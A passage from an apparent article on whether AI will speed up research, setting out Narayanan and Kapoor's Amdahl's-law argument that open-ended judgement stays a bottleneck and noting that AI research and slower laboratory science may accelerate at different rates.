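Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped lead the shadow evaluations, disagree. They expect rapid progress on verifiable tasks, including making AI systems more efficient, but doubt this will be enough for explosive progress in AI research as a whole. They treat judgement in open-ended research as a separate bottleneck that better scores on verifiable tasks won't automatically remove. More targeted training or better scaffolds might remove it, and they plan to measure how quickly that happens. Even then, they think limits on computing power or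 the need for real-world data could slow research.

Their argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If AI made 80% of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only 4.8 times faster, because the remaining 20% would take up nearly all of the time.

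By the same rule, a speed-up of 1.7 requires AI to take over only 41% of the work if it does that part instantly. METR's estimate therefore fits both views. AI might have sped up mostly coding and other checkable work, with people still making the open-ended decisions, or it might already be making some of those decisions. The forecasts for 2027 can come true only if the remaining work also shrinks quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that at least part of it won't.

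Both sides could also be right, but about different fields. An AI company can find out within hours whether a new training method lowers the cost of training, so AI research might accelerate sharply even if agents keep favouring incremental hypotheses. A laboratory that studies ulcers would benefit from the stronger models, but it would still have to choose which explanation to spend the next year testing.
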